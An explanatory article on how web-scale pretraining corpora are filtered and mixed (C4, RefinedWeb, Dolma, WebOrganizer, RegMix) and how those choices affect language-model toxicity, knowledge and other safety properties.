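# How the mix and filtering of pretraining text affect the safety of language models

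## What is in a web-scale training corpus?

A language model is a program that predicts text, and developers train one in two main stages. During pretraining, the longer stage, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and adjusts its internal weights to better predict each next token. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of a recipe, it writes the rest, and given the opening of an abusive forum thread, it often writes more abuse. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions, using example answers and the ratings that people or other models give to its attempts.

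Most pretraining text comes from the web. Developers filter this text by dropping pages they do not want, and mix it by setting the proportions of the different kinds of page that remain. They usually do this to raise scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But the same choices determine how much abuse, pornography, fiction and technical instruction a model learns from, so they may also affect how safe the model is.

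Web-scale training corpora usually start with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives the archives away. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that one two-week crawl collected 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The crawl is not a fair sample of the web because, as the Mozilla Foundation points out, the crawler favours pages on sites that other sites often link to. Common Crawl also deliberately keeps hate speech because some of its users study it, and leaves its removal to whoever trains a model on the archive.

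### Topic and format

For some years, the builders of large web datasets published them with no summary of their contents, and nobody can read two billion pages to find out what is in them. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called WebOrganizer to provide such a summary. It labels every page with one of 24 topics (what the page is about) and one of 24 formats (what kind of document it is).

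A web page with a recipe for lentil soup has the topic Food & Dining and the format Tutorial. A customer's review of a soup restaurant has the same topic, but its format is User Review. Instructions for laying a patio are also a Tutorial, with the topic Home & Hobbies. Topics and formats are easy to confuse when their names sound alike. A research paper about contract law has the format Academic Writing, not Legal Notices, and an excerpt from a novel about a first date has the topic Social Life, not Literature.

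People had to design the format categories by hand because automatic grouping mostly misses them. Wettig and colleagues ran a standard clustering algorithm, which groups pages with similar numerical representations, and compared the 24 clusters with their own topic and format labels. The clusters scored about 0.46 against topic and only 0.13 against format, on a scale where 0 means that two labellings are independent and 1 means that they coincide. A developer who explores a corpus by clustering will therefore find topics such as health, sport and politics, but will mostly miss that some of the health pages are tutorials and others are advertisements.

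To label pages by topic and format, Wettig and colleagues wrote a short definition of each category and prompted Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large open model from Meta, to choose the best match from a page's address and text. Running this model over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so they trained two 140-million-parameter classifiers to imitate it, one for topic and one for format. Each classifier trained first on a million pages labelled by a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and then on 80,000 pages labelled by the large model. The two classifiers then labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens drawn from Common Crawl.

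The small classifiers match the large model's labels on 93.5% of pages for topic and 91.8% for format, falling to 80.5% for the hardest format. These figures cover only pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, which excludes about a fifth of the format labels. Reordering the categories and examples changed the large model's own labels on 2 to 3% of these pages.

Errors of this size could matter a good deal for a small category, though they hardly matter for a big one. If the classifier wrongly labeled one in 500 tokens from the rest of the corpus as Legal Notices, those tokens would make up a third of the category's measured share.

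Other developers have adopted the scheme or built similar ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes sorting web data into the same 24 topics before setting the proportion of each. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025) presents a 24-trillion-token dataset with its own taxonomy, which covers complexity and quality as well as topic and format.

### The shares

The table lists the categories that matter most for safety, with definitions slightly shortened from Wettig and colleagues. All are formats except Adult, a topic for which they give only a name. The last column multiplies each share by the 200 billion tokens.

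| Category | What it covers | Share of tokens | Tokens (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal Blog | An individual's writing, typically on personal experiences and opinions | 22.9% | 45.8 |
| Comment Section | Comment sections and discussion forums with multiple posts, such as Reddit | 8.3% | 16.6 |
| Tutorial | Recipes, do-it-yourself instructions, online lessons; the page must contain the actual instructions | 3.6% | 7.2 |
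| Spam / Ads | Mostly spam, keyword stuffing for search engines or short advertisements, or no apparent purpose | 2.2% | 4.4 |
| Creative Writing | A short story, chapters of a novel, a poem or song lyrics | 1.9% | 3.8 |
| Q&A Forum | User forums with an explicit question-and-answer format, such as Stack Exchange | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Legal Notices | Terms of service, disclaimers, privacy policies, licence agreements | 0.6% | 1.2 |
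| Adult (topic) | No further definition | 1.1% | 2.2 |

Personal blogs are the largest format, twice the size of product pages, the next largest at 11.5%. Topics are spread much more evenly, and the largest, Entertainment, makes up only 8.1%.

The three kinds of text that developers most often want to remove make up a small share of this corpus: about 4.4 billion tokens of spam and advertising, 1.2 billion of legal notices and 2.2 billion on adult topics. The absolute amounts are still not negligible. Wettig and colleagues trained their test models on about 29 billion tokens each, and a random sample of that size from this corpus would contain about 640 million tokens of spam and advertising.

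It is tempting to add the three figures and conclude that 3.9% of the corpus is unwanted. The sum is wrong, or at least too high. Every page has exactly one format, so spam and legal notices cannot overlap, and together they make 2.8%. But every page also has a topic, and a spam page that advertises pornography counts once under Spam / Ads and again under Adult. The correct total is

2.8% + 1.1% − (the share of tokens on adult pages that are also spam or legal notices).

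The combined share must lie between 2.8% and 3.9%, or between 5.6 and 7.8 billion tokens. Finding the exact value requires counting the overlap, because general statistics about the corpus are not much help. Topic and format are close to independent on average (0.10 on the same 0-to-1 scale), but adult pages seem to be an exception. If adult pages and spam were independent, the overlap would be 2.2% of 1.1%, or about 48 million tokens, which is negligible. An average over 576 combinations can hide strong exceptions, however. *LinMix* (2026), a later study of data mixing on the same corpus, reports that the larger half of the combinations covers 94% of the text, so many of the rest are nearly empty. The public manifest of *Dolma3*, a corpus of about six trillion tokens, lists both topic and format labels. In one batch of adult pages, a great many have the format Spam / Ads and a great many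 others have the format Creative Writing. One batch is not enough to estimate the overlap in a whole corpus, but it is enough to rule out assuming that there is none.

The labels are also coarse, because they apply to whole pages. WebOrganizer's released dataset, *Corpus-200B*, stores one top topic and one top format per page. A cookie notice at the bottom of a news story therefore counts as news, and the 0.6% for Legal Notices covers pages that are mainly legal text but not the legal boilerplate on other pages.

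Fiction raises a similar difficulty, because narrative also appears in other kinds of text. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, scored about 13 million passages from an earlier open corpus for features of storytelling such as conflict, a character's point of view and the order of events. They treat narrative as a matter of degree and found it spread unevenly across sources, topics and formats. One of their sample passages, a nervous first-person account of a job interview, scores high on character and events although nobody would classify it as fiction. The 1.9% labelled Creative Writing covers stories, verse and lyrics, so a developer who removed all of it would still leave plenty of narrative in the blogs.

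### Raw crawls look different

All these shares describe text that had already been filtered. Wettig and colleagues began with 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, applied heuristic filters (simple rules that catch noisy pages) and removed duplicates. About one token in eight remained, and they labelled only that text. The 2.2% figure is therefore spam's share of the filtered text. Its share of the raw crawl could be much higher, but their figures cannot show how much.

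In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) compared harmful pages in Common Crawl with those in two filtered datasets built on it, C4 and FineWeb. They had GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, classify a million pages from each of the three. A page was "toxic" if it promoted harm, for instance by praising suicide or explaining how to commit fraud. It was "topical" if it discussed such a subject without promoting harm, as a news report or a clinic's advice page would.

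Toxic pages made up 4.1% of the Common Crawl sample, 2.1% of C4 and 3.9% of FineWeb. Toxic sexual content fell from 2.2% in the raw crawl to 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb, but toxic pages about self-harm rose from 0.9% to 1.6% in FineWeb. Topical pages rose from 3.4% in the raw crawl to 6.8% in C4 and 10.6% in FineWeb. Mendu and colleagues attribute much of that rise to the filters' removal of shopping pages, which leaves news, health and law as a larger share of the remaining text.

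These percentages are approximate because GPT-4 Omni misclassifies some pages. On 491 pages labelled by experts, it found 79% of the toxic ones, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. The percentages also aren't directly comparable with WebOrganizer's, because they are shares of pages classified by intent, while WebOrganizer reports shares of tokens classified by subject. Comparing the 2.2% of raw pages with toxic sexual content to the 1.1% of tokens on adult topics therefore does not show that filtering halves the amount of pornography.

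### Five safety properties

Researchers use "safe" to mean at least five different things, and whether any of this text makes a model less safe depends on which one they mean.

Toxic generation is how often a model writes text that a toxicity classifier flags as profane, sexual, insulting, hateful or threatening. Researchers usually measure it by giving a base model the beginning of a passage and checking the continuation. Mendu and colleagues did this with 10,376 snippets of web pages and six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. They labelled each opening and its continuation together, and 26.8% of the results counted as toxic, averaged over the models. The rate was 76% after toxic openings, but some of that toxicity may come from the openings themselves. The 12% rate after non-toxic openings is better evidence of what the models add. These results don't show the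 effect of filtering, because Mendu and colleagues tested existing models and left training on filtered text for future work.

Toxicity recognition is how well a model can tell toxic text from harmless text when asked. A content moderator needs this ability but never has to write insults.

Compliance with harmful requests is measured on the finished assistant. Researchers ask it for help with something harmful, such as fraud, either directly or through a trick prompt. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. A polite guide to forging prescriptions counts as a successful attack, even though a toxicity classifier may not flag it.

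Dangerous knowledge is information that would materially help someone do serious harm, such as a method for making a pathogen spread more easily. Having this knowledge is different from complying with requests for it, because a model can know something and refuse to share it. If someone later trains the model to stop refusing, it still has the knowledge. A model that never acquired the knowledge cannot give much help, even if it is willing.

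Default character is harder to define. It is how an assistant tends to behave when nobody has told it to play a role, such as whether it flatters users or becomes hostile when they contradict it.

One filter can affect these five differently. Suppose a developer deletes every page that a toxicity classifier flags. The model then has fewer insults to imitate, so it should generate less toxic text. It also has fewer examples of insults to learn from, so it may get worse at recognizing them. Its dangerous knowledge may barely change, because a virology paper contains no abuse and the filter keeps it. The effect on compliance is hard to predict, since refusals come largely from post-training. A model trained on little harmful text might have less to offer an attacker, or it might distinguish harmful text too poorly for refusal training to work well.

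Mendu and colleagues warn that a crude filter may flag a medical article on suicide prevention because it contains the term "self-harm". Deleting such pages removes examples of how a careful person answers someone in distress, which could affect the assistant's default character even as its toxicity score improves.

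## How are spam, adult pages and legal boilerplate found and removed?

Developers remove these three kinds of text for different reasons. They remove spam because it has no content worth learning. A model trained on pages of search keywords, for example, mostly learns to write more of them. Adult pages may be well written, but developers remove them mainly because of company policy and legal risk. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) sets out Google's safety policies, which aim to keep its models from producing sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. The latter is illegal almost everywhere. Developers remove legal boilerplate, such as privacy policies, because thousands of sites publish nearly the same text.

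A filter can detect spam by its unusual statistics, such as the same phrase appearing forty times on one page. It can usually recognize a pornographic page by its address or vocabulary. Boilerplate looks like ordinary prose, so finding it requires comparing pages with one another. Developers therefore run several filters in a row, usually starting with those that need the least computation, so that the ones that need more have fewer pages to process.

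Three public corpora are documented well enough to show how this filtering works. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) introduced C4, which Google built from one month of Common Crawl. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) described the five-trillion-token corpus built for the Falcon models. *Dolma* (2024) presents a three-trillion-token corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Of the three, only Dolma has classifiers for hateful and sexual text.

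### Addresses and text extraction

Penedo and colleagues check a page's address before anything else, because this takes almost no computation. They started from a public blocklist of 4.6 million sites, originally meant for universities. Almost 99% of the entries are adult sites and only 390 are categorized as hate or racism, so the list filters out little toxic text of other kinds.

A blocklist can also remove a lot of harmless text. When Penedo and colleagues ran theirs over 832 million pages, it matched 6 million. They inspected every address with more than 4,000 matches and found blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites among them. They removed the sites that were on the list by mistake, which numbered fewer than 100 but were large enough to account for a significant portion of the matches.

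No blocklist is complete, so filters also check the web address for certain words. An unmistakable word such as "groupsex" gets an address banned even when it is part of a longer string. "Porn" has to appear as a whole word, and milder words such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort" count only if at least two of them appear. The filters don't look for "ass" inside longer strings, because "Massachusetts" contains it. These checks miss an erotic story on a general blogging platform, because its address is ordinary.

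The next step turns the page's code into plain text. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version, which Raffel and colleagues used, but it includes menus and advertisements. Penedo and colleagues instead used the original code and ran trafilatura, an open-source program that tries to keep only a page's main content. A good extractor removes cookie banners and footers without a specific rule for them. When it makes a mistake, it typically damages content with an unusual layout. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, reports that public extractors often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, and Reflection wrote its own extractor.

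Developers usually check the language at this point. C4 includes a page only if a classifier is at least 99% confident that it is in English, while RefinedWeb requires a score of at least 0.65. The check also removes some spam, because pages that score low in every language usually contain no natural text. After these steps, 48% of RefinedWeb's original pages remain.

### Rules for lines and pages

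C4's rules are simple enough to list in full.

| Rule in C4 | What it removes |
| --- | --- |
| A line does not end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | The line |
| A line has fewer than three words | The line |
| A line contains "Javascript" | The line |
| A line contains a policy phrase such as "terms of use", "privacy policy" or "cookie policy" | The line |
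| A page has fewer than five sentences | The page |
| A page contains the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" | The page |
| A page contains a curly bracket, as program code often does | The page |
| A page contains any word on a list of obscene words | The page |
| The same three sentences in a row occur more than once in the corpus | All copies but one |

The Javascript rule targets warnings to turn on Javascript. The policy rule targets cookie notices and links to terms of use. *FineWeb-zhtw* (2024), which adapts the C4 rules to Traditional Chinese, lists the phrases that the policy rule looks for. Both rules can remove useful text, because a "line" in extracted text is often a whole paragraph. A news report about a company's new privacy policy loses the paragraphs that contain the words "privacy policy", and a programming lesson loses those that mention Javascript.

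*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) measured C4's rules one at a time and found that the policy rule, which targets boilerplate directly, removes less than 0.5% of tokens, while the punctuation rule removes about 30%. Menu items, buttons and cookie prompts rarely end in a full stop, so the punctuation rule probably catches most of them anyway. It also removes headings, lists of ingredients and many lines of verse. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that the punctuation rule doesn't work for a multilingual corpus, since many languages use other punctuation. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.modifiers.string.c4*, a module in a toolkit for preparing training text, still discards text that contains policy phrases and cites C4 as the source of the idea.

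C4's word list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", has drawn the most criticism. A single match anywhere removes the entire page. Raffel and colleagues grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as material unlikely to help with their tasks, and did not present the list as a safety measure. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out*, ran the list over samples of Common Crawl, and the most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". At least two of these words also have inoffensive uses, such as "Dick" as a man's name.

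Most of the text that the word list removes is probably not pornography. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) released a second version of C4 made with every filter except this one. That version is 380 gigabytes and the standard one is 305, according to Oumi, a toolkit for training models, so the list removes about a fifth of the text that passes every other filter. Mendu and colleagues found toxic sexual content on only 2.2% of raw pages.

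Filters that remove any page containing a listed word are more likely to remove long documents. If each thousand words of ordinary prose has a 2% chance of containing a listed word, a 500-word page has about a 1% chance of removal, and a 20,000-word court opinion or novella has a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

Penedo and colleagues filter adult content from RefinedWeb by web address alone, arguing that word lists applied to page text block medical and legal pages. For spam, they use heuristics from MassiveWeb, an earlier DeepMind corpus. These remove pages that repeat too many lines, paragraphs or word sequences, and pages with an unusual length or too many symbols for the number of words. Other rules delete stray lines, such as "3 likes", "items in cart" or a line that is mostly in capitals. If the flagged lines contain more than 5% of a page's words, the rules remove the whole page.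 About 23% of the original pages remain at this point.

Heuristics of this kind measure surface features of a text, so they miss fluent spam and remove valuable text that looks unusual. Reflection applied the standard MassiveWeb thresholds to web pages on mathematics, code and science that it had chosen to keep for Beam. The thresholds would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each group, about 1.8 trillion in all.

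Reflection's answer was to sort pages by subject first and then search for rules that suit each subject. A language model graded a sample of pages from 0 to 4, and a program tried out many simple rules on the sample. It scored each rule by its efficiency:

efficiency = (average grade of the text kept − average grade of all the text) ÷ share of tokens removed.

A rule that removes 10% of the tokens and raises the average grade from 2.0 to 2.1 has an efficiency of 1. Deleting pages at random has an expected efficiency of 0. Before accepting a rule, Reflection also inspected examples of pages the rule would remove and pages it would keep.

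### Duplicates

Deduplication is the main way to remove legal boilerplate that fills a whole page. The earlier steps are unlikely to reject a privacy policy, because it is written in fluent English, with full stops and no obscene words.

Comparing every pair of pages in a crawl would take too long, so Penedo and colleagues use a shortcut called MinHash. A program breaks each page into short overlapping sequences of tokens and runs them through a hash function, which turns each sequence into an effectively random number. The program keeps only the smallest number. It repeats this with many other hash functions, and the resulting short list of minimums represents the whole page.

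The lists are useful because of a simple fact about probability. Take all the distinct sequences that occur in page A, page B or both. Each of them is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two pages get the same minimum when that sequence occurs in both of them, so the probability of a match is

J(A, B) = (number of sequences in both pages) ÷ (number of sequences in either page).

Suppose two shops fill in the same privacy template with their own names and addresses, and the two pages share 900 of 1,000 distinct sequences. About 90% of their minimums will agree, and the program marks them as near-duplicates. Penedo and colleagues report that MinHash is very good at finding such templates, including filler text that spammers spread across many sites and licences that differ only in the names. They also search for identical passages of at least 50 tokens and cut them out of pages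 that are otherwise different.

Deduplication removes about half of the text that reaches it, and the finished RefinedWeb contains little more than a tenth of the original pages. Deduplication normally keeps one copy of each template and any policy that a lawyer wrote from scratch, which helps to explain why legal notices still made up 0.6% of the deduplicated corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled. It can also delete useful repetition. Judges quote the same statutes at length, so a rule against identical passages may remove the statute from an opinion.

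Pipelines built from similar parts can give different results. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared two such pipelines on raw pages that had passed language identification. C4's filters kept 46.8% of the pages, while FineWeb's kept 33.2%.

### Classifiers

A quality classifier is a small model that scores how closely a page resembles text the developer considers good. OpenAI trained one for GPT-3, using Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit as good examples. Such a classifier can reject a dull advertisement that breaks no filtering rule, but it can also mark down a well-written page because of its subject. Reflection tested two widely used public classifiers on a small set of hard cases, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. The classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.52, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Reflection's own classifier scored 0.91, but Reflection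 also chose the cases and the labels, so part of the gap may come from a different idea of quality. These scores don't show whether the classifiers remove harmful text.

Toxicity and adult-content classifiers look for harmful text directly. The Dolma team trained two on Jigsaw's public collection of labelled comments, one for "hate" and one for "NSFW" (not safe for work, meaning mostly sexual content). Both use FastText, a method fast enough to run over trillions of tokens. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits four filters, including HateBERT, which was trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse.

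Such differences can greatly change which text gets flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three classifiers over sentences from Common Crawl that mention a named person: a FastText model like Dolma's, a public tool called Profanity Check, and Google's Perspective API, which scores the toxicity of comments. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and Profanity Check flagged 2,155, but only about 950 were flagged by both. That is 35.8% of the sentences FastText flagged, and about a quarter of those that either tool flagged.

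Perspective appears to agree better with the others. Profanity Check also flagged 90% of the sentences Perspective flagged, and FastText flagged 77%. But Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, which may be the most blatant ones. Stranisci and Hardmeier also required a probability of at least 0.8 from Perspective and Profanity Check, and a lower threshold would have changed the overlap. Nobody labelled the sentences by hand, so the figures can't show which classifier is right, but they do show that two developers who both say they "removed toxic text" may have removed largely different sentences.

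Mendu and colleagues attribute many errors to having only two labels, safe and toxic. They add a third, topical, which lets a filter keep a clinic's advice on sexual health while removing pornography. They also object that most existing tools classify sentences, although the harm in a web page may depend on a long context. Perspective detected only 51% of the toxic pages in their set of 491 expert-labelled pages. The test was difficult for Perspective because the pages included fraud instructions and misinformation, which it was not built to detect.

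Running GPT-4 Omni over a whole crawl would be too expensive, so Mendu and colleagues used its labels on 253,000 pages to train a small classifier, HarmFormer. It takes up to 1,024 tokens and labels the text safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. For sexual content, 92% of its toxic labels were correct, and it found 88% of the toxic pages. For hate and violence, those figures were only 59% and 44%. Many of the pages wrongly labeled toxic were news reports that repeated hateful statements. GPT-4 Omni also supplied the reference labels for this test and makes the same mistake with news reports, so HarmFormer's accuracy could be lower if measured against human labels.

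### Personal data

Removing personal data usually means editing a page rather than dropping it. The Dolma team considered Presidio, a Microsoft tool that uses models to recognise personal details, but judged it too slow for a corpus of Dolma's size. They instead used regular expressions, which are patterns that match text of a fixed form, to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on a network). These patterns miss names, home addresses and medical histories, which have no fixed form. They can also match text that isn't personal data, such as the software version 10.2.0.1, which has the same form as an IP address.

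### Five pages in two pipelines

The table applies the published rules of C4 and RefinedWeb to five invented pages. The spam page repeats hotel keywords without forming sentences. The pornographic page is on a well-known adult site. The sexual-health page belongs to a clinic and has "safe-sex" in its URL. The privacy policy is a shop's copy of a common template. The court opinion concerns a sexual assault and comes from CourtListener, a free archive of American case law.

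| Page | C4 | RefinedWeb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spam page | Dropped: its lines lack final punctuation, and it has fewer than five sentences | Dropped by the heuristics for repetition |
| Pornographic page | Dropped by the word list | Dropped by the address blocklist, before text extraction |
| Sexual-health page | Dropped by the word list, because it contains "sex" | Kept: one mild word in the address is not enough |
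| Privacy policy | Loses the lines with policy phrases and most repeated sentences; a fragment may remain | Passes every rule, then dropped as a near-duplicate unless it is the copy that stays |
| Court opinion | Dropped by the word list if it contains a listed word, which is likely | Dropped by address |

C4 treats the clinic and the adult site the same way. RefinedWeb distinguishes them, but only because it ignores the words on a page, so it would also keep a pornographic story on an unlisted site with a harmless-looking address. A classifier like Dolma's could flag that story, but it might also flag the clinic's page, depending on how high the developer sets the threshold.

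RefinedWeb excludes the court opinion because it is hosted on CourtListener, not because of its content. Penedo and colleagues excluded that site, Wikipedia and several others because developers often add them from separate curated collections and would otherwise get them twice. The same opinion on a court's own website would pass the address filter. A page's absence from a web corpus is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw it. If Dolma's patterns for personal data were applied to the opinion, they would mask a lawyer's phone number but leave the victim's name.

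HarmFormer's labels would, in principle, separate the clinic from the adult site. The court opinion would be harder to classify because the judge describes violence and quotes threats in order to rule on them, and HarmFormer misclassifies some similar news reports.

### What developers disclose

Such an exercise is possible only when a developer publishes its rules, and fewer developers now do. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on English language models and grouped the methods for keeping out harmful text into eight strategies. Three select good text. A developer can use only authoritative sources (BERT, an early Google model, learned from Wikipedia and books), start from pages that people have recommended, such as links with at least three upvotes on Reddit, or use a quality classifier. Another three remove bad text, using toxicity classifiers, rules such as word lists,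 or blocklists of web addresses. The last two are human review (volunteers chose sites for the BLOOM model, for example) and "safety policy", meaning the developer reports following its own policies.

The first reports on language models did not discuss harmful text. After critics drew attention to the problem around 2021, several developers published their filters and data. More recent reports tend to include only a sentence or two about filtering. Google's report on the first Gemma model, for example, says that heuristics and classifiers removed harmful or low-quality content, but it doesn't identify which heuristics or classifiers were used.

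The survey lists no filtering strategy for ten models, all from 2023 or 2024, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The count slightly overstates the decline because it includes Alpaca and Zephyr, whose developers post-trained other companies' base models and had no pretraining corpus of their own to filter.

The 2026 *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions "careful input data pre-processing" and the removal of certain personal information and other sensitive data. This description could apply to almost any of the methods above.

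Reflection's report on Beam describes quality filtering in far more detail than safety filtering. It gives the amount of web text left after each filtering step. English web text outside the technical subjects fell from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion after near-duplicates were removed, to 14.9 trillion after the heuristics and to 6.7 trillion after the quality classifier. The report's one paragraph on safety filtering states that Reflection removed NSFW content and scrubbed sensitive personal data, but it includes no threshold, error rate or amount removed. Reflection plans to add detection tailored to individual harms for future models.

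Some developers now start from text that others have already filtered. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Datakit, the pipeline of an open project, Marin. Datakit combines 152 open datasets totaling 25.25 trillion tokens. Deduplication across all of them removed 2.13 trillion tokens, about 8%. This is a much smaller share than in RefinedWeb, perhaps because many of the datasets had already been deduplicated.

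Datakit then sorts the remaining documents into 40 topics and five quality bands, for a total of 200 groups. The Marin team trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups and used the results to predict which mixture would score best on benchmarks. This system may sample a low-quality page less often instead of removing it. Held argues that low-quality text has some use because much of the input a model later receives will be messy.

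Most of Datakit's text comes from a few large suppliers, including the Allen Institute, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb. Their decisions about adult pages carry over to Datakit, which cannot restore a page that a supplier has deleted. To find out why a clinic's page is missing from Marin's training text, someone would have to check the suppliers' filters as well as Datakit's.

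## Does selecting text for quality also make it safer?

The Marin team chose its mixture by predicting benchmark scores. It did not check for abuse or pornography in the process, but any change in the proportions also changes how much of each the model is trained on. Tuning for accuracy could therefore unintentionally make a model safer if the pages that raise scores contain less of this material, or less safe if they contain more.

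### Tuning a mixture for accuracy

A data mixture is the proportion of training text that comes from each domain. A domain is any subset of the text that the developer treats as a unit, such as tutorials or pages about health. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, defines the goal as finding the mixture that produces the best-performing model. Researchers commonly measure performance by the loss on held-out text, which is how badly the model predicts text it was not trained on. Finding the best mixture directly would require training a full-size model on every candidate, so practical methods all use some shortcut.

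Wettig and colleagues used a shortcut called RegMix, which generalises from many tiny models. They ran it once for their 24 topics and once for their 24 formats, drawing 512 random mixtures each time. Some mixtures stayed close to the corpus's real proportions, while in others, most of the text came from a few domains. They trained a model with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of each mixture. All 512 runs together took about 360 hours on one NVIDIA H100 chip.

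They scored every tiny model on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions on many subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. Models this small get few such questions right, so counting correct answers would reveal little. Wettig and colleagues instead measured how surprising each model found the correct answer after five worked examples:

loss = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) ÷ length of the answer in bytes.

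Next they fitted a regression that predicts this loss from the 24 proportions. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. They tested the regression by using it to rank 50 of the 512 mixtures, which they had held back from the fitting. The rank correlation with the true order was about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match.

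Evaluating the regression takes almost no time, so the search for the best mixture could test half a million candidates in each of 15 rounds. Each round centred on the best mixtures found so far, and a small penalty kept the result near the corpus's own proportions. Wettig and colleagues capped each domain at 6.5 times its natural share so that they could draw 30 billion tokens from their 200-billion-token corpus without repeating pages.

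The researchers combined the two mixtures by multiplying each topic's share by each format's share. The tuned topic mixture was 25.5% Science & Technology and the tuned format mixture was 16.9% Academic Writing, so academic writing about science and technology got 0.255 × 0.169, or 4.3%, of the tokens. They then trained a model with about a billion parameters on the combined mixture and tested it on nine benchmarks.

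Wettig and colleagues compared mixing domains with filtering by two quality classifiers. FineWeb-Edu is trained to predict the scores that a large Llama model gave web pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext is a simpler model that uses words and pairs of words to score pages by their resemblance to a reference collection, which consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. With each classifier, they kept the highest-scoring pages until they had enough tokens. To combine a classifier with a mixture, they used the mixture to set a quota for each domain and the classifier to select pages to fill it.

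| Method of choosing the text | Average accuracy on nine benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Random sample of the corpus | 51.6% |
| Topic mixing | 53.7% |
| Format mixing | 53.4% |
| Topic and format mixing | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu with topic and format mixing | 56.2% |
| DCLM-fasttext | 55.1% |
| DCLM-fasttext with topic and format mixing | 56.1% |

Mixing alone gained about as much as FineWeb-Edu, and the two together gained more than either. The gap between 54.6% and 54.2% is too small to rank the methods.

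The nine benchmarks test knowledge and common sense, not safety, and the search optimised only two of them. A developer could use the same method to target safety by measuring how often each tiny model writes toxic text and fitting the regression to that. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system, AutoMixer, that predicts scores for several groups of capabilities at once. Its tuned mixture brought large gains in coding and mathematics but modest losses on several common-sense tasks. A property left out of the target can get worse in the same way, and the search will not correct for it.

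The method's main weakness, that its results may not hold at larger scales, would also apply if the target were safety. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that a domain's importance often changes inconsistently as the amount of data grows, so the best mixture for a billion tokens may not be the best for a trillion. Wettig and colleagues are also uncertain how well their mixtures transfer to larger models.

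### What the tuned mixtures contain

A quality filter also produces a mixture, although nobody sets it. If the filter scores encyclopedia articles above product pages, the text it keeps will have a larger share of encyclopedia articles and a smaller share of product pages. Wettig and colleagues recovered these implicit mixtures by counting the topics and formats of the pages that each classifier selected. The table gives shares of tokens, in percent, for three mixtures tuned by RegMix and for the implicit mixtures of the two classifiers.

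| Category | Corpus | Tuned for MMLU | Tuned for HellaSwag | Tuned for both | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.0 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Tutorial | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic Writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 16.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
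| Comment Section | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Creative Writing | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Spam / Ads | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Legal Notices | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All five mixtures have less spam and fewer legal notices than the corpus, but they differ in how they treat adult pages. The mixture tuned for MMLU drops them, while the one tuned for HellaSwag raises their share to 2.7%. In a training run of 29 billion tokens, that is about 780 million tokens of adult text instead of 320 million.

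Wettig and colleagues don't explain the increase. Many HellaSwag items describe people doing everyday physical things, and the same mixture also raises the shares of sport, fashion and home improvement, so the regression may favor plain descriptions of bodies and actions. The increase may also be noise, since the adult topic is the smallest of the 24. A developer who tuned for HellaSwag without checking the topic shares would have more than doubled the pornography in the training text.

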